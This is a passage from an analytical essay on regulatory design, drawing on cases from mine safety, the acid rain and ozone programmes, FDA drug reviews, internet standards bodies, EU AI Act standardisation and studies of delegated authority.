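MSHA still had a stronger power that it failed to use, so its real authority was much weaker than its formal authority. Since 1977 it had been able to declare that a mine showed a "pattern of violations", after which every further serious violation would stop work in the affected area. In more than thirty years it had never successfully applied this to any mine. Companies could delay the process by contesting their citations, and a computer error had left Upper Big Branch off the list of candidates.

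Staffing contributed as well. Hicks (2025) reports that investigations blamed an understaffed agency for weak enforcement, and MSHA's internal review found that many of the district's inspectors were inexperienced. An independent panel concluded that proper enforcement might have prevented the explosion. Budget and staffing cuts had also preceded a series of coal mine disasters that killed 28 people in 2006 and 2007 (Claims Journal, 2013). A narrow mandate can't make up for too few experienced inspectors, and four visits a year may achieve little if inspectors miss the dust.

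### The acid rain programme

Defenders of narrow mandates often have the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in mind when they discuss broad agencies. In the 1990s it had about 17,000 staff working on air, water, waste, pesticides and much else. But the acid rain programme, one of its most successful, had a single aim and a small office, usually estimated at between 50 and 100 staff, depending on the year and on who is counted.

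Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which falls as acid rain and damages lakes and forests. In 1990 Congress decided to cut the industry's emissions to 8.95 million tons a year by 2010, about half their level in 1980. The EPA gave each power station a number of allowances every year, and at the end of the year the station had to hand over one for each ton of sulphur dioxide it had emitted. A company that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances or save them for later, and one that found cuts expensive could buy more.

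The largest power stations joined in 1995 and most others in 2000. Each had to fit continuous monitors to its chimneys and send the hourly readings to the EPA, which checked them by computer. If 2,000 boilers run all year, they produce

2,000 × 8,760 ≈ 17.5 million

hourly readings. A hundred people could not collect so many measurements by visiting plants, but they can look into the few that seem wrong.

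Congress also removed most of the decisions that usually occupy a regulator. The law listed the allowances for the first group of power stations and set an automatic penalty of $2,000, rising with inflation, for every ton emitted without an allowance. The company also had to offset each excess ton the next year. An allowance usually cost a few hundred dollars or less, so companies had little reason to cheat, and because the penalty was automatic, officials did not have to negotiate fines. The office ran smoothly with very little discretion, which is almost the opposite of how admirers of empowered teams expect a small unit to succeed.

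The power stations in the programme complied fully in the first five years and almost fully afterwards. Their emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 11.2 million in 2000 and just over 5 million in 2010.

The programme doesn't deserve credit for all of this. The economists Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero showed in 1998 that emissions had been falling before it started, mainly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper in the Midwest. Much of the fall after 2005 came as companies prepared for stricter rules under other parts of the Clean Air Act.

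The same law also limited nitrogen oxides from coal-fired boilers, and the same EPA office ran that programme with the same kind of monitors. Companies could average emissions across their own boilers, but they could not buy allowances from anyone else. Compliance was nearly complete there too. This suggests that the monitors and clear limits made companies comply, while trading mainly reduced their costs.

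A small office could not have run every EPA programme this way. Fertiliser, for example, washes into rivers from hundreds of thousands of farms, and nobody can fit a monitor to the edge of every field. The acid rain office also depended on the rest of the agency for lawyers and laboratories, and on the states, which continued to enforce limits on local air pollution.

The programme's narrow aim also had a drawback. An allowance covered a ton of sulphur dioxide wherever a power station released it, although a ton released upwind of a large city harms far more people than one released in open country. In *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller (2018) estimated that trading saved companies about $210 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard, but that health damage was about $2.4 billion higher than if each power station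 had kept to its own allocation. The second comparison is not entirely fair to trading, because under those fixed allocations companies could not have used allowances saved from earlier years, and total emissions would have been lower. It still shows how a programme can meet its target with near-perfect compliance and miss much of the harm.

The office could not correct this, because Congress had written the target into law. Fixed rules let a small office run the programme, but they also prevented it from responding to better science. By the early 2000s scientists had found that the fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide killed thousands of people a year, and that the cap should have been much lower. In 2005 the EPA used its broader powers over air pollution to try to tighten the cap, but a court rejected that rule in 2008 and the EPA had to write another. The price of an acid rain allowance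 fell almost to zero as new limits became stricter than the old cap.

### The ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, dealt with that difficulty better. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three related chemicals. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

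The Protocol has separate procedures for tightening existing limits and adding new chemicals. A new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But a two-thirds majority, including most rich countries and most developing ones, can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty, and the change binds every member without ratification. Members used this procedure six times between 1990 and 2007. They reached agreement without a vote, but a country that wanted to hold out knew the others could outvote it.

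Panels of experts told members how fast they could phase out CFCs. The technical panel consists largely of engineers and chemists, many from companies that used the chemicals. They examine one use of CFCs at a time and report what could replace them. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that these panels sped up the phase-out because the experts also solved problems together and took the answers back to their firms. Using industry experts risks capture, but the risk was smaller here because many firms wanted to sell or adopt the substitutes.

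The climate treaties have a far wider scope than the ozone treaties. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 covers greenhouse gases from power stations, vehicles, cement works, cattle and forests. Its members have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The climate secretariat has around 450 staff, compared with about twenty at the ozone secretariat, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990.

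Narrow scope probably helped the ozone negotiators. They could discuss one use of one chemical with people who understood it, whereas climate negotiators have to deal with much of the world economy. But the ozone problem was also far easier. A couple of dozen companies made almost all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Several expected to profit from the substitutes, which they could patent and sell at a higher price. About a hundred fossil fuel producers account for most industrial emissions, so that industry is fairly concentrated too, but oil companies have much more to lose from a ban because oil is their main asset.

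The costs were very different too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cited estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would still have been $1.4 trillion if it had acted alone. For Kyoto, an estimate from the same period put American costs at $325 billion and benefits at only $12 billion. Economists now expect much more damage from climate change than they did then, so the Kyoto figures are out of date. But they help to explain why the American government led the Montreal negotiations and abandoned the Kyoto ones.

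The pesticide methyl bromide gives a rough test of how much substitutes mattered, because the same treaty and panel system covered it. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers said they had no good alternative for killing soil pests, and their government obtained exemptions for them for another eleven years. The Protocol worked more slowly when the substitute was worse and the users had political support.

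### How much do treaties change?

Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a simple score for this in 2000. It divides the reduction that a treaty caused by the largest reduction worth making:

score = (emissions without the treaty − actual emissions) / (emissions without the treaty − best achievable emissions).

Suppose that countries emit 40 units of a pollutant under a treaty and that the best achievable level is 10. If they would have emitted 100 without the treaty, it achieved 60 of a possible 90 units of reduction, a score of 0.67. If firms were already changing their products and would have cut emissions to 60 anyway, it achieved 20 of a possible 50, a score of 0.4. The score depends heavily on what emissions would have been without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

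The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined this problem for CFCs in 1997. They found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country acted in its own interest, and concluded that the early Protocol may largely have recorded cuts its members were willing to make anyway. Their data end before the treaty became much stricter and before its fund began paying developing countries to switch, so the finding provides little evidence about the later phase-out.

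A narrow scope is not enough to make a treaty work. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 set European countries a target of cutting one pollutant, sulphur, by 30 per cent. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that the countries that ratified it made large cuts, but that the treaty itself had no detectable effect. The countries that joined were those that already planned to reduce sulphur. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues compared 14 international regimes and found that those facing harder political problems generally did worse, although good institutions and a solid understanding of the problem could partly make up for this. Studies of this kind cover too few regimes to separate the effect of a narrow treaty from that of an easy problem, since negotiators tend to write narrow treaties for problems they think they can solve.

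Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* that countries with Kyoto climate targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. But their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. Some of the pollution had in effect moved abroad. The Montreal Protocol made it harder to shift pollution this way by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which also gave those countries a reason to join.

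The ozone treaty also moved some harm. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do no significant damage to ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. For years the treaty did not limit them, because it covered only chemicals that deplete ozone. The switch was still good overall, since CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing five or six times as much warming pollution each year as Kyoto's first targets aimed to. In 2016 its members widened the treaty by agreeing to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

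## Do small teams and committees work better than large ones?

The acid rain office needed no more than about a hundred people because machines did its measuring and Congress had already made most of its decisions. Other regulators need people to read applications and settle disputes. A small group usually settles a dispute faster, but a large staff gets through more applications. People who praise small teams tend to be thinking of disputes, while people who complain about understaffed regulators are often waiting for an answer to an application, so both can be right about the same agency.

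The number of people who must agree on a decision can differ greatly from the number who work for the regulator. A medicines agency with thousands of reviewers may let one official sign each approval, while a board with a staff of five may have forty members who all expect a say in decisions.

### How many people should make a decision?

A group of *n* people contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, which makes 28 pairs for eight people and 780 for forty. If every member has to discuss a draft with every other, a group five times as large needs almost 28 times as many conversations. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project could make it later still.

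A hierarchy removes most of those conversations. If the forty people work in five teams of eight, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 5 × 28 = 140 pairs within the teams and 10 among the leaders, for a total of 150 instead of 780. But an inspector who notices something important to another team has to pass it on through two leaders, and either of them may forget it or think it trivial.

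Dividing the work sensibly also helps, because most pairs of people then have nothing to discuss. The internet's designers, for example, split it into layers so that an engineer working on email does not have to consult one working on cables, as long as both respect the agreed connections between layers. Timothy Simcoe (2013) used data from the two main internet standards bodies to show how this modular design goes with a specialised division of labour. People still have to agree on the connections, and that work is as hard to divide as before.

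A committee's decision rule can matter more than its size. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. If a single objection blocks it, a committee of eight will pass the proposal 66 per cent of the time and a committee of forty only 13 per cent of the time. But if it takes four objections to block the proposal, the committee of forty will pass it 86 per cent of the time.

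Large groups can also be more accurate. If each official has a 60 per cent chance of judging a case correctly, a majority of nine officials will be right 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 41 about 90 per cent. This result, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, holds only if the officials make their mistakes independently. Officials who have the same training and have read the same briefing will often be wrong together, and then increasing the group from nine to 41 improves accuracy very little.

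Some evidence comes from research teams. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams were more likely to produce work that replaced earlier ideas, and large teams were more likely to build on existing ones. A regulator might want a small team to invent a new kind of test, but most of its staff apply existing rules, and the study gives no reason to think that fewer people would do this better.

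### Staffing and the speed of drug reviews

The best evidence on staffing comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. In the 1980s, drug companies and patients complained that reviews took too long. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay a fee with each application. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet deadlines, and it used the money to hire reviewers.

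Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied how FDA review times for 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 varied with the size of the agency's staff and the applicant's characteristics. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money available for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

Olson, an economist, credited the fee programme itself with a 50 per cent increase in the speed of review, which would cut review time by a third. Earlier growth in staff complicates her account. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), the number of review staff had been growing rapidly for about five years before the law took effect, because Congress had increased the FDA's ordinary budget. Mark Fendrick, who co-wrote the staffing study, concluded, "If you want more rapid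 assessment of new drugs, hire more people." He added that anyone worried about the industry's influence could find the money elsewhere.

The two explanations overlap because the fees paid for many of the later reviewers. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If every 100 extra staff cut review times by 3.3 months, about 420 extra people would account for the whole fall. That is plausible because the FDA planned to hire about 600 people with the fees in the first five years.

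But the estimate of 3.3 months is uncertain. Staff numbers rose steadily from 1980 to 1998, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that improved steadily over the same years, such as computers or the quality of companies' applications. Companies may also have applied more often when they expected a quick answer. In *Commands and Estimates*, a technical note on the article, Carpenter wrote that he was still developing models to allow for this. The effect must also level off as staff numbers grow, because approval times can't fall below zero.

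### Why more reviewers can mean shorter waits

Each application is largely a separate job, so adding reviewers did not cause the trouble Brooks described. A chemist, a toxicologist, a statistician and a doctor may have to work together on one drug, but they don't need to consult the team reviewing a different drug. A second team can double the number of reviews without making the first team's meetings longer.

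Extra staff can also shorten waiting times by more than one might expect. Suppose that a division can finish μ applications a year and that λ arrive. If applications arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the simplest mathematical model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision as

1 / (μ − λ) years.

With nine applications arriving each year and the capacity to finish ten, an application takes one year on average. If the division hires enough people to finish twelve, the average falls to four months. A 20 per cent increase in capacity cuts the time by two thirds because applications spent most of the year waiting for a reviewer. The figures would differ in a real division, which handles several applications at once, but added capacity has the same disproportionate effect in any queue where the staff are nearly always busy.

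An agency can hire more specialists without adding people to make the final decision. At the FDA, specialists write their reviews, and one senior official reads them and approves or rejects the drug. If that official can't keep up, however, finished reviews will pile up and the new specialists will make little difference.

### Deadlines and safety

A government that wants faster decisions might set deadlines instead of hiring more staff. By 2008 the FDA had promised to decide on 90 per cent of drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law forced it to meet these deadlines, but as KFF Health News explains, Congress considered the FDA's record on them whenever it renewed the agency's power to collect fees. If the FDA missed too many, it could lose a large part of its budget.

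In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that once the FDA had deadlines for reviewing drugs, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, looking at what happened to each drug once patients were taking it.

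| Later problem | Odds for approvals just before a deadline, relative to others | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 per cent of the other drugs had to be withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of those approved just before a deadline had to be withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be small or very large.

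Difficult cases might explain part of the pattern. A drug with doubtful evidence takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the last two months before its deadline, and it may be more dangerous whatever the FDA does. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had presumably raised difficult questions too. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012 Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that the rush interfered with discussion late in the review.

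The deadline study suggests that pressure for a quick answer can cause problems that hiring might prevent, because a reviewer with fewer applications can meet the same deadline without skipping anything. The study did not test whether more staff would have prevented these problems.

### How the internet's engineers reach agreement

Writing technical standards is a different kind of work, because the writers have to settle on one text. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers communicate over the internet. It can't enforce them, but equipment that ignores them may not be able to connect to other manufacturers' equipment. Despite its name, the IETF is permanent, and anyone can take part. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) records that 21 people attended its first meeting in 1986 and that by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more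 than 2,000.

Nobody could follow everything the IETF does. Perkins (2024) counted 8,711 documents by 6,200 authors and about 2.5 million emails on 1,200 mailing lists. The IETF copes by dividing into working groups, each with a charter that sets out the problem it should solve, the documents it should produce and their deadlines. A steering group of experienced engineers has to approve every charter. This stops groups from overlapping and makes it harder for someone whose idea has failed in one group to try it in a friendlier one.

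A charter narrows a group's mandate without limiting its membership. The chair can refuse to discuss an interesting feature if the charter does not cover it, however many people have joined the mailing list. Most groups therefore have modest workloads. The typical group among the 249 that Simcoe later studied considered seven proposals, although the internet security group considered 123.

Anyone can send a proposal to a working group, but it expires after six months unless its authors revise it. Members argue over it by email and at three meetings a year. The chair then decides, normally without a vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which requires much more than a bare majority but not unanimity. Under IETF guidance from 2014, chairs should consider whether the group has properly answered each technical objection, not how many people made it, so a hundred new members repeating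 an answered objection should not change the result.

Once the chair has declared a consensus, members of the working group have a last chance to comment. The steering group then reviews the proposal, invites comments from everyone in the IETF, and either sends the text back or publishes it. Thousands of people may influence a standard, but a chair and a steering group of about twenty make the decisions. The chair can overrule a few determined objectors, much as the committee of forty could proceed despite three objections.

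The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, separates its participants more strictly. Experts who have committed a minimum amount of time form the working group, and everyone else can contribute through a public mailing list. W3C's *Design by committee* explains that people who care about only one detail would slow the working group down, but often have useful comments on that detail. It acknowledges that the IETF manages with a single open group, but the IETF's subjects are more technical and attract fewer people from outside the field.

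### Why internet standards slowed down

IETF standards first proposed in 1993 took 490 days on average, while those first proposed in 2001 took 1,002. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) linked the slowdown to conflicts between participants who had money at stake once the internet became a business, rather than to the IETF's enormous growth over the same period.

An earlier version of the article, Simcoe (2010), sets out the theory in detail. Each committee member favours a different design, and the committee can adopt one only if everybody accepts it. The designs improve over time, so some delay is worthwhile. The committee will wait too long only if members gain privately from having their own design chosen and the winner has no cheap way to compensate the losers. For instance, a company that has built a product around one design would have to pay for new engineering work if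 a rival's design won. Microsoft and AOL were competing over instant messaging when both sent proposals to the same IETF group.

To test the theory, Simcoe had to separate commercial conflict from other causes of delay, such as a lazy chair or a difficult technology. He compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes through the same process. Standards set requirements for manufacturers. Informational and experimental documents only describe ideas or give advice, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial interests cause delay, having more commercial members in a group should slow its standards more than its other documents.

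He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a group's mailing list that had commercial email addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Across 773 standards and 393 other documents, each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time for a standard relative to the time for other documents (95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 12 days). Commercial participation rose by about 30 points between 1993 and 2003, which implies

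30 × 7.8 = 234 days,

or nearly eight months. Other versions of the comparison gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. The effect was clearest for standards close to the software that people use, where companies were inventing new products, and weaker for the older standards underneath. Proposals by academics and non-profit organisations also took longer, perhaps because they had fewer favours to trade with large companies.

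The eight-month estimate is partly due to other documents becoming slightly faster in the more commercial groups. For standards alone, each extra point was associated with a delay of 4.2 days, or about four months for a 30-point rise. The average time for a standard was growing by 49 days a year, or 490 days over the decade. Commercial conflict therefore accounts for about a quarter to a half of the slowdown, depending on the estimate used.

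The time for other documents grew too, by 31 days a year, although hardly anyone had a reason to obstruct them. Something else must have slowed both kinds of document. It may have been size, or the technology may have become more complicated. Proposals may also have had to wait for the small steering group that every successful one had to pass through, since the number of new proposals in Simcoe's sample rose from 58 in 1993 to 379 in 2001. In that case, the IETF's delays would have come from having too few people at the last stage, not too many in the working groups.

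Simcoe allowed for how busy each group was, but he did not report a separate effect of the number of members. His theory gives no clear prediction about the effect of size. Each member has a one in ten chance of winning in a committee of ten but only one in a hundred in a committee of a hundred, so members of larger committees have less reason to hold out for their own designs. However, members of large committees often combine into a few camps, and a hundred people in three camps may bargain much as three people would. His 2006 chapter is a preliminary study of committee size, scope and membership.

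There is good evidence that commercial conflict delays standards, but little evidence either way about committee size. A smaller committee would not help much if its members were the three companies with the most to lose. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe propose letting a neutral outsider break the deadlock. In their model, each party waits for the others to give up, and the one with the best proposal tends to wait longest, so the process selects good proposals but wastes time. An outsider's intervention can improve on both endless waiting and an immediate random choice, even if the outsider does not know which proposal is best.

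### European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. The law states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. A provider can prove that it complies without following the standards, but if it follows one that the European Commission has formally recognised, the authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

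In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They gave the job to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021. The same standards had to suit medical software, exam marking and border control. The IETF's steering group would probably have divided such a task into many charters. JTC 21 also divided it among several working groups, but their standards have to fit together because one company may need to follow them all.

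National standards bodies choose the experts who sit on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in early 2025. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth came from civil society. The commercial share was lower than the IETF's, which passed 80 per cent in 2001, although the two figures measure different things. But JTC 21's members disagree about more than rival designs. A company may want a standard that it can meet with its existing paperwork, while a workers' rights group may want one that would keep some products off the market, a conflict they can't easily settle by trading patents.

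JTC 21 missed the deadline, and in April 2025 its chair said the work would continue into 2026. The size of the committee may have contributed, but the timetable was optimistic for a committee of any size. The Commission had allowed about 700 days for ten subjects, while an average IETF standard took 774 days and usually dealt with one fairly narrow technical problem. The European Parliament and national governments were also still negotiating the text of the AI Act for much of JTC 21's first year of work on the standards, so the experts were writing detailed standards for a law that might change.

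In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures. They handed the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. They also let JTC 21 skip the usual second vote on the final text and publish a standard as soon as it passed the public "enquiry", when national bodies comment and vote. The first draft, on quality management, entered its enquiry at the end of that month. The new target for the main standards was the fourth quarter of 2026.

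These measures meant that fewer people wrote the text and others had fewer chances to block it, while outsiders could still comment. That resembles the IETF's arrangement. The risk is that the drafting group will change something important after the enquiry, and national bodies will have no second vote to reject it. A small drafting group should save a lot of time if the main problem was too many people editing the same pages. It will save less if the members disagree about what the law should require, because companies and campaigners can continue the argument during the enquiry.

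It is too early to judge the measures, because CEN and CENELEC hoped to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026, which had only just begun in October. The high-risk duties were due to start applying that August. European lawmakers have postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, largely because companies did not have standards to follow. Even after a standard is published, the Commission must check it and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies can rely on the legal presumption.

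If the standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act also lets the Commission bypass the committee by writing "common specifications" with a similar legal effect. The Commission could then act as the outsider in Farrell and Simcoe's model, although it is not entirely neutral, because it wants the law to work and has promised to make compliance easier. The possibility alone may encourage members of JTC 21 to compromise, if they think officials would write something worse.

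### Which tasks need many people?

A regulator needs a large staff when its work consists of many separate cases. Two inspectors can visit twice as many mines as one, and two teams can review twice as many drugs. If a government halves such a staff, it will get fewer inspections or longer queues, however talented the remaining people are. A small staff is enough when there are few cases, as with British fertility clinics, or when machines do the routine checking.

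A small group should write anything that has to be a single coherent judgement, such as the wording of a rule or the findings of an accident investigation. The group may still need evidence from hundreds of others. The IETF and W3C both let outsiders contribute without giving each of them a veto. This seems better than excluding them, since somebody on a mailing list may be the only person who has noticed a fault.

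Writing a set of connected standards falls between these cases. Adding experts at the start can help if a small group first decides how the parts will fit together and then gives each part to a separate team. Adding them near the end is more likely to cause the delays Brooks saw at IBM, because newcomers have to learn what everyone else has agreed and will want to reopen some of it.

Leaving a decision to very few people has risks, even when a large staff has prepared it well. In 2021 a few FDA officials approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it removed a protein from patients' brains. One of the two main trials had failed to show that it slowed patients' decline. In November 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers had voted that the more favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewers had also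 objected, but the officials were free to disagree with both groups. Three advisers resigned after the approval, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

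## What does the authority to decide add?

Giving officials more authority tends to improve their work when their superiors are slow or poorly informed, and to worsen it when the officials' goals differ from the public's. Most of the direct evidence comes from government purchasing and construction rather than regulation. Two American accident boards suggest that a public body can change how an industry behaves without the power to issue orders.

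### Formal and real authority

The FDA officials who approved aducanumab had formal authority, because the law gave them the right to decide, and real authority, because they approved the drug against the advice of people who had studied the evidence. Some officials have only one of these. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide but may need a subordinate's information to decide well.

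Suppose the head of an inspectorate has to choose a remedy for a polluting factory, and an inspector recommends one. If the head knows the factory well, she picks the remedy she thinks best. Otherwise she accepts the recommendation, because a remedy chosen without knowing the factory might be disastrous. In that case the inspector has real authority but no formal authority.

An inspector who expects the head to overrule him has less reason to investigate the factory. If she gives him the right to decide, he will investigate more, but he may choose a remedy that is easier for him to supervise or better for his career. Delegation therefore makes more use of his local knowledge, but the head loses control over the remedy.

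Let *E* be the chance that the head knows the best remedy, *e* the chance that the inspector finds out about the options, and α the value to the head of the inspector's favourite remedy, where her own favourite is worth 1. If she keeps the decision, she can expect

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

If the inspector decides, he takes her suggestion only when he has learned nothing himself, so she can expect

*e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*.

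The inspector works harder when he decides than when the head does. In an invented example, his favourite remedy is worth 1 to him and hers is worth 0.5, and the effort of investigating reduces his benefit by ½*e*². If she decides, his work benefits him only when she is uninformed, so he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. If he decides, he chooses *e* = 1 − 0.5*E*. The table gives the results for the head, with the best remedy worth 100.

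| Chance that the head knows the best remedy | Inspector's favourite worth 90: head decides | Inspector's favourite worth 90: inspector decides | Inspector's favourite worth 60: head decides | Inspector's favourite worth 60: inspector decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 83 | 58 | 56 |
| 50% | 73 | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| 90% | 91 | 90 | 91 | 74 |

The head should delegate if the inspector wants nearly what she wants and she doesn't already know the answer. Otherwise she should keep the decision. In the table, when the inspector's favourite is worth 90, a head who keeps the decision does worse if she knows the answer half the time than if she knows it a fifth of the time, because her interference discourages him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it can be better to give a manager more subordinates than she can supervise closely, since a busy manager can't interfere much.

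A subordinate can gain real authority without any change in the rules when the superior has too many people to supervise, when a decision is too urgent for her to check, or when she is known for intervening only in important matters. If several superiors share the benefit of supervising someone, each may leave the checking to the others. But if they want different things, each may have a reason to look closely and a chance to block the subordinate.

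Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can act without prior approval but the superior can stop the action later at some cost. For example, an inspector could close a dangerous plant at once, and headquarters could reopen it the following week, but probably would only if the closure was a serious mistake.

Subordinates may also hide what they know. If an inspector's aims differ greatly from the head's, he may withhold information about a factory so that she can't learn enough to overrule him. He has less to fear from telling her if the decision is his. If they want much the same thing, he may tell her even when she can overrule him, because he expects her to use the information in a way he likes.

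None of this is an argument against checking for bribery. Aghion and Tirole distinguish the search for a good option from cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checks simply improve behaviour. An inspectorate could sensibly let its staff choose remedies and still examine their bank accounts.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

The best evidence from a regulator concerns discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules. The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat could close factories, cut off their water and electricity or make them install equipment, but it had too few qualified inspectors to visit them all as often as the rules required. Its officials decided which factories to visit.

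J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that runs field experiments, describes how researchers worked with the board on a trial covering 960 highly polluting plants. They assigned 481 at random to receive extra inspections and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group would get one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, so it could expect

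1 + 3 × 0.66 ≈ 3

inspections a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections relative to the comparison group. Officials had no say in which plants in the first group received the extra visits.

Compliance improved only slightly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) suspected that this was because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. But the trial alone could not separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of less discretion, because it added inspections and removed officials' discretion over the extra ones at the same time. The researchers used its results to build a model of how the board chose its targets.

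In the model, officials might inspect the plants they thought dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants received less than one inspection a year. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how officials and plants behave, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's finding on compliance.

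Officials were using their discretion well, but Duflo and colleagues found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The value of discretion also depends on what would replace it. Johnson and his colleagues estimated that, for American workplaces, machine learning might have chosen targets better than officials did.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan, 2025) describes a later experiment in Gujarat that tested an emissions market as a replacement for the old rules. It covered 317 plants in and around the city of Surat, all of which had continuous monitors. About half joined the market, which had a cap on total emissions and financial penalties for plants without enough permits. Their emissions of fine dust and soot fell by 20 to 30 per cent relative to the plants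 that stayed under the old rules. In this case fixed penalties worked better than officials' judgement about whom to punish, much as they had in the American acid rain programme.

### Buying paper and building roads

Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) tested decision authority more directly in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, though not in a regulator. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officials who bought supplies such as paper and printer ink for public offices in 26 districts. Before an office could pay for a purchase, the provincial accountant general's staff had to approve the paperwork. These monitors were supposed to prevent waste and corruption, but they could also delay an approval or ask for more documents until the official gave them something in return.

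The researchers randomly divided the officials into four groups. The first received more autonomy, with cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that monitors could demand. The second could win bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. The third received both, and the fourth continued as before. Because the goods were ordinary, the researchers could compare the prices that different offices paid for nearly identical items.

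Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9 per cent without reducing quality, while bonuses had little effect on average. Autonomy reduced prices most where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, and little or not at all where the monitor approved purchases promptly. Bonuses reduced prices only where monitors were prompt, because a bonus for bargaining harder is of little use to an official who can't get the purchase approved.

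This is strong evidence that removing a bad approver saves money, but it doesn't show that approval is generally wasteful, since officials with prompt monitors gained little when freed from them. It also concerns goods with a market price. Anyone with the invoices can discover that an official paid twice the usual price for paper, but a regulator's lenient decision may look reasonable for years.

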